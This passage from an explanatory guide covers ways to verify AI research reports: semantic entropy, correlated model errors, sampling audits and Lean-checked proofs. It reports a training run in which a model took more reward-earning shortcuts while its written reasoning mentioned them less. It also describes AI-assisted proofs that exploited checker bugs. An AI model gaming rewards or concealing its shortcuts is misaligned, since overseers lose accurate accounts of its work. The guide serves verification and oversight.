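Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time on average. For ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, the figure was 69%. Kossen and colleagues later trained small programs, called semantic entropy probes, to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state during a single answer, which avoids most of the computation needed to generate repeated answers.

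Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one try to the next. A model without web search could answer "100 ml" for Heathrow ten times out of ten, giving an entropy of 0, and be wrong every time. Changing the question can expose errors that exact repetition misses, which is one reason Kelly and colleagues test models on close variants of each task. A traveller could ask whether a 500 ml bottle may go through security at Heathrow and check whether the reply is consistent with the limit the chatbot gave before.

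### Asking another model

Checking a claim with a second model helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The table shows how likely an answer is to be correct when both models give it, depending on how often they both get the same question wrong.

| When one model is wrong, the other is wrong too | How often they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | One model's errors exposed by disagreement |
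|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 50% of the time | 90% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Always | 100% | 10% | None |

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If they share half their errors, that chance is about 6%, but they also agree more often, which may make the user more confident. Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

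Disagreement between models is useful whether or not their errors are independent, because it shows that at least one model is wrong. A second model helps more when the user gives it the relevant source, as the PolitiFact study described by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center found. The manager could paste in the panel's statement and ask for the sentence that supports or contradicts a pause. She can then read that sentence herself in a few seconds, without depending on the model's judgement.

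### Reading the model's reasoning

Many systems show some of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Reading it can help a user find a wrong assumption, such as the wrong airport or year, but the reasoning shown does not prove how the model reached its answer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to making that model safe. The model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the training process put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, signs that the model was taking shortcuts to earn a high score rose by 26%, while words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model's mentions of shortcuts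 stayed roughly constant.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a commercial chatbot's reasoning misleads. They do show that training can make a model's account of its work less complete without improving the work.

If a model writes "I checked Heathrow's website", the user should look for a link to the page and open it. A software log of the pages the model opened is better evidence than the model's own description, but a model can open a page and still report it incorrectly.

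### Auditing a long report by sampling

The invented report is short enough to check in full, but a report with 400 claims is not. At five minutes per claim, roughly the pace of Fan and colleagues' human markers, checking all 400 would take more than 33 hours, while checking 30 would take two and a half hours.

The 30 claims need to be a random sample, which the reader can draw by numbering every claim and using a random number generator. Checking only the first 30 would miss any rise in errors towards the end, and checking the 30 with the most convenient links would favour claims that are easy to support.

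Suppose a reader checks a sample of 30 claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰. If the error rate is 10%, the chance is about 4%, so a rate much above 10% would be surprising. A rate of 5% would produce the same result 21% of the time, so the reader cannot rule it out. In general, if a reader checks n claims and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

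| Randomly chosen claims, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if a check of 30 claims from the 400-claim report finds no errors, about 36 of the 400 could still be false. If one of the 30 is false, the best estimate of the error rate is 3.3%, but the upper limit rises to about 15%.

Checking a random sample of claims measures the overall quality of a report but is a poor way to find a particular mistake. If one false claim would overturn the conclusion, a random sample of 30 claims out of 400 has only a 7.5% chance of including it. The reader should therefore check every claim the conclusion depends on and sample from the rest.

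Neither kind of check will find an omission, because there is no claim to test. Before reading the report, it helps to write down what a complete answer should cover. The manager might list "what to do if ML-KEM turns out to be weak". The invented report leaves this out, although the panel recommends designing systems so that an organisation can quickly replace one encryption method with another. The panel also encourages combining methods based on different mathematics and choosing the highest security level that each application can support.

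### What a machine-checked proof settles

The invented report presents the result as beyond doubt because a computer has checked the proof. For mathematics, this is a much stronger check than asking another chatbot. Lean, the program Anthropic used, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms by fixed rules. According to Faisal, Lean checked 132 main theorems in Anthropic's four papers, and AI models wrote the formal proofs. A reader who accepts the formal statements of the theorems doesn't need to trust those models or follow their arguments.

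Even professional mathematicians benefit from checking proofs with software such as Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project gives a short piece of code that looks like this theorem but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean would reject any attempted proof. But a mistake can also make a statement easier to prove than the intended one, and Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

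Reading the statement of a theorem can take a lot of work. Xena Project describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof ran to thousands of pages. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up around 5,600 lines of code. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that the software proved it, since a careless definition would probably have made it false. This evidence is reasonable, but it does not rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

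Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper doesn't cover its main result. Xena Project counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may wrongly assume that the check covers everything in the paper.

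The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists several more things to check, including whether the code compiles and whether it relies only on standard axioms. Users can add false axioms to Lean or skip part of a proof with the "sorry" command. Software can test for both, but an expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim if Lean's standard library does not already state the theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, also notes that people still need to verify the statements.

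A formal proof can also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and finds that the Lean version does not correspond to the written argument. This mismatch does not invalidate the formal proof, and a theorem with one valid proof is true even if another proof of it is flawed. But the fact that the formal proof passes Lean's check is not evidence that the written argument is sound.

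Lean itself can have bugs. In July 2026, somebody published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. It also passed a week-old version of a separate checker, nanoda, by exploiting an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report, and a newer version of nanoda had already fixed its bug.

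Two independent checkers are normally much safer than one, because they are unlikely to both miss a random mistake. But an AI system searching for a proof that the checkers will accept does not make mistakes at random, and may find the rare invalid argument that gets past both. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean now came with four additional kernels, the programs that check proofs, and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote a proof that the checking method used by one of these kernels is consistent.

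Checking a proof with more kernels, the programs that verify it, cannot fix a claim that goes beyond the theorem. Six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files on the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, but a self-audit by the website found 13 statements on its pages that claimed more than the files proved.

The invented report makes this mistake about ML-KEM. Anthropic's theorem is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the number of steps an attack needs grows as the mathematical structure gets larger. Such a result may not matter in practice. Suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps, where n is the size of the structure. For sizes above about 1,010, the second attack is faster, and its advantage keeps growing. At a size of 256, it needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁸ steps, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for the first. A correct proof that the second attack is eventually faster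 would not help anyone break a system of size 256.

The panel expects the real attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will make the NIST standards easier to break. Nobody can use Lean to answer that question until someone finds an improved attack or proves that none exists. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo also distinguishes formal correctness from practical danger, and contrasts this with news coverage that described the result as cracking advanced encryption. Whether a medical practice should change its encryption also depends on factors the theorem does not cover, including its budget, its software and how long its records stay sensitive.

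### Before an organisation adopts a research tool

An organisation that will use an AI research tool hundreds of times can measure p for its own questions instead of guessing. It should test the tool on questions whose answers its staff have already established, preferably from internal work that the tool cannot find online. The questions should resemble the ones staff will ask, with extra ones from areas where tools tend to fail, such as recently changed rules. It should also include some questions with no known answer, to check whether the tool reports that none is known.

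The rule of three helps to set the size of the trial. If the organisation can tolerate errors in at most 2% of answers, it needs about 150 answers with no errors to be reasonably sure that the tool is good enough. It should choose this standard before it sees the results, because a team that already likes the tool will be tempted to excuse its mistakes.

Staff should also answer some of the questions in their usual way, so the organisation can compare their errors and time with the tool's. If the tool saves three hours of research but its report takes two and a half hours to check, the net saving is half an hour.

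After an organisation adopts an AI tool, staff should log every error they find. A useful entry includes the question, the date, the tool's version, the false claim, the source the tool cited and how somebody noticed the error. If most of the errors concern outdated rules, the organisation can require staff to check every rule against the official page and spend less time on claims that are rarely wrong.

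The log will contain only the errors that people catch. To estimate how many they miss, a manager can plant known errors in some draft reports and remove any that remain before the reports go out. If staff find 14 of 20 planted errors, they are catching about 70%. If the log lists 35 real errors, the tool probably made about 50, and staff missed about 15. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so some planted errors should cite real sources that do not support the claim.

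Updates can change a tool's results even when the questions stay the same. A new release of Lean stopped two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files from compiling, although the files had not changed. An organisation should therefore keep some of its trial questions private and run them again after each major update.

One named person should be responsible for the tool and have the time to read the log and the authority to suspend the tool's use. This person should decide which tasks staff may use it for, choose who checks the results, and receive complaints from people outside the organisation. Otherwise each employee may assume that somebody else has checked the report, and a customer who spots a false claim may have nobody to tell.
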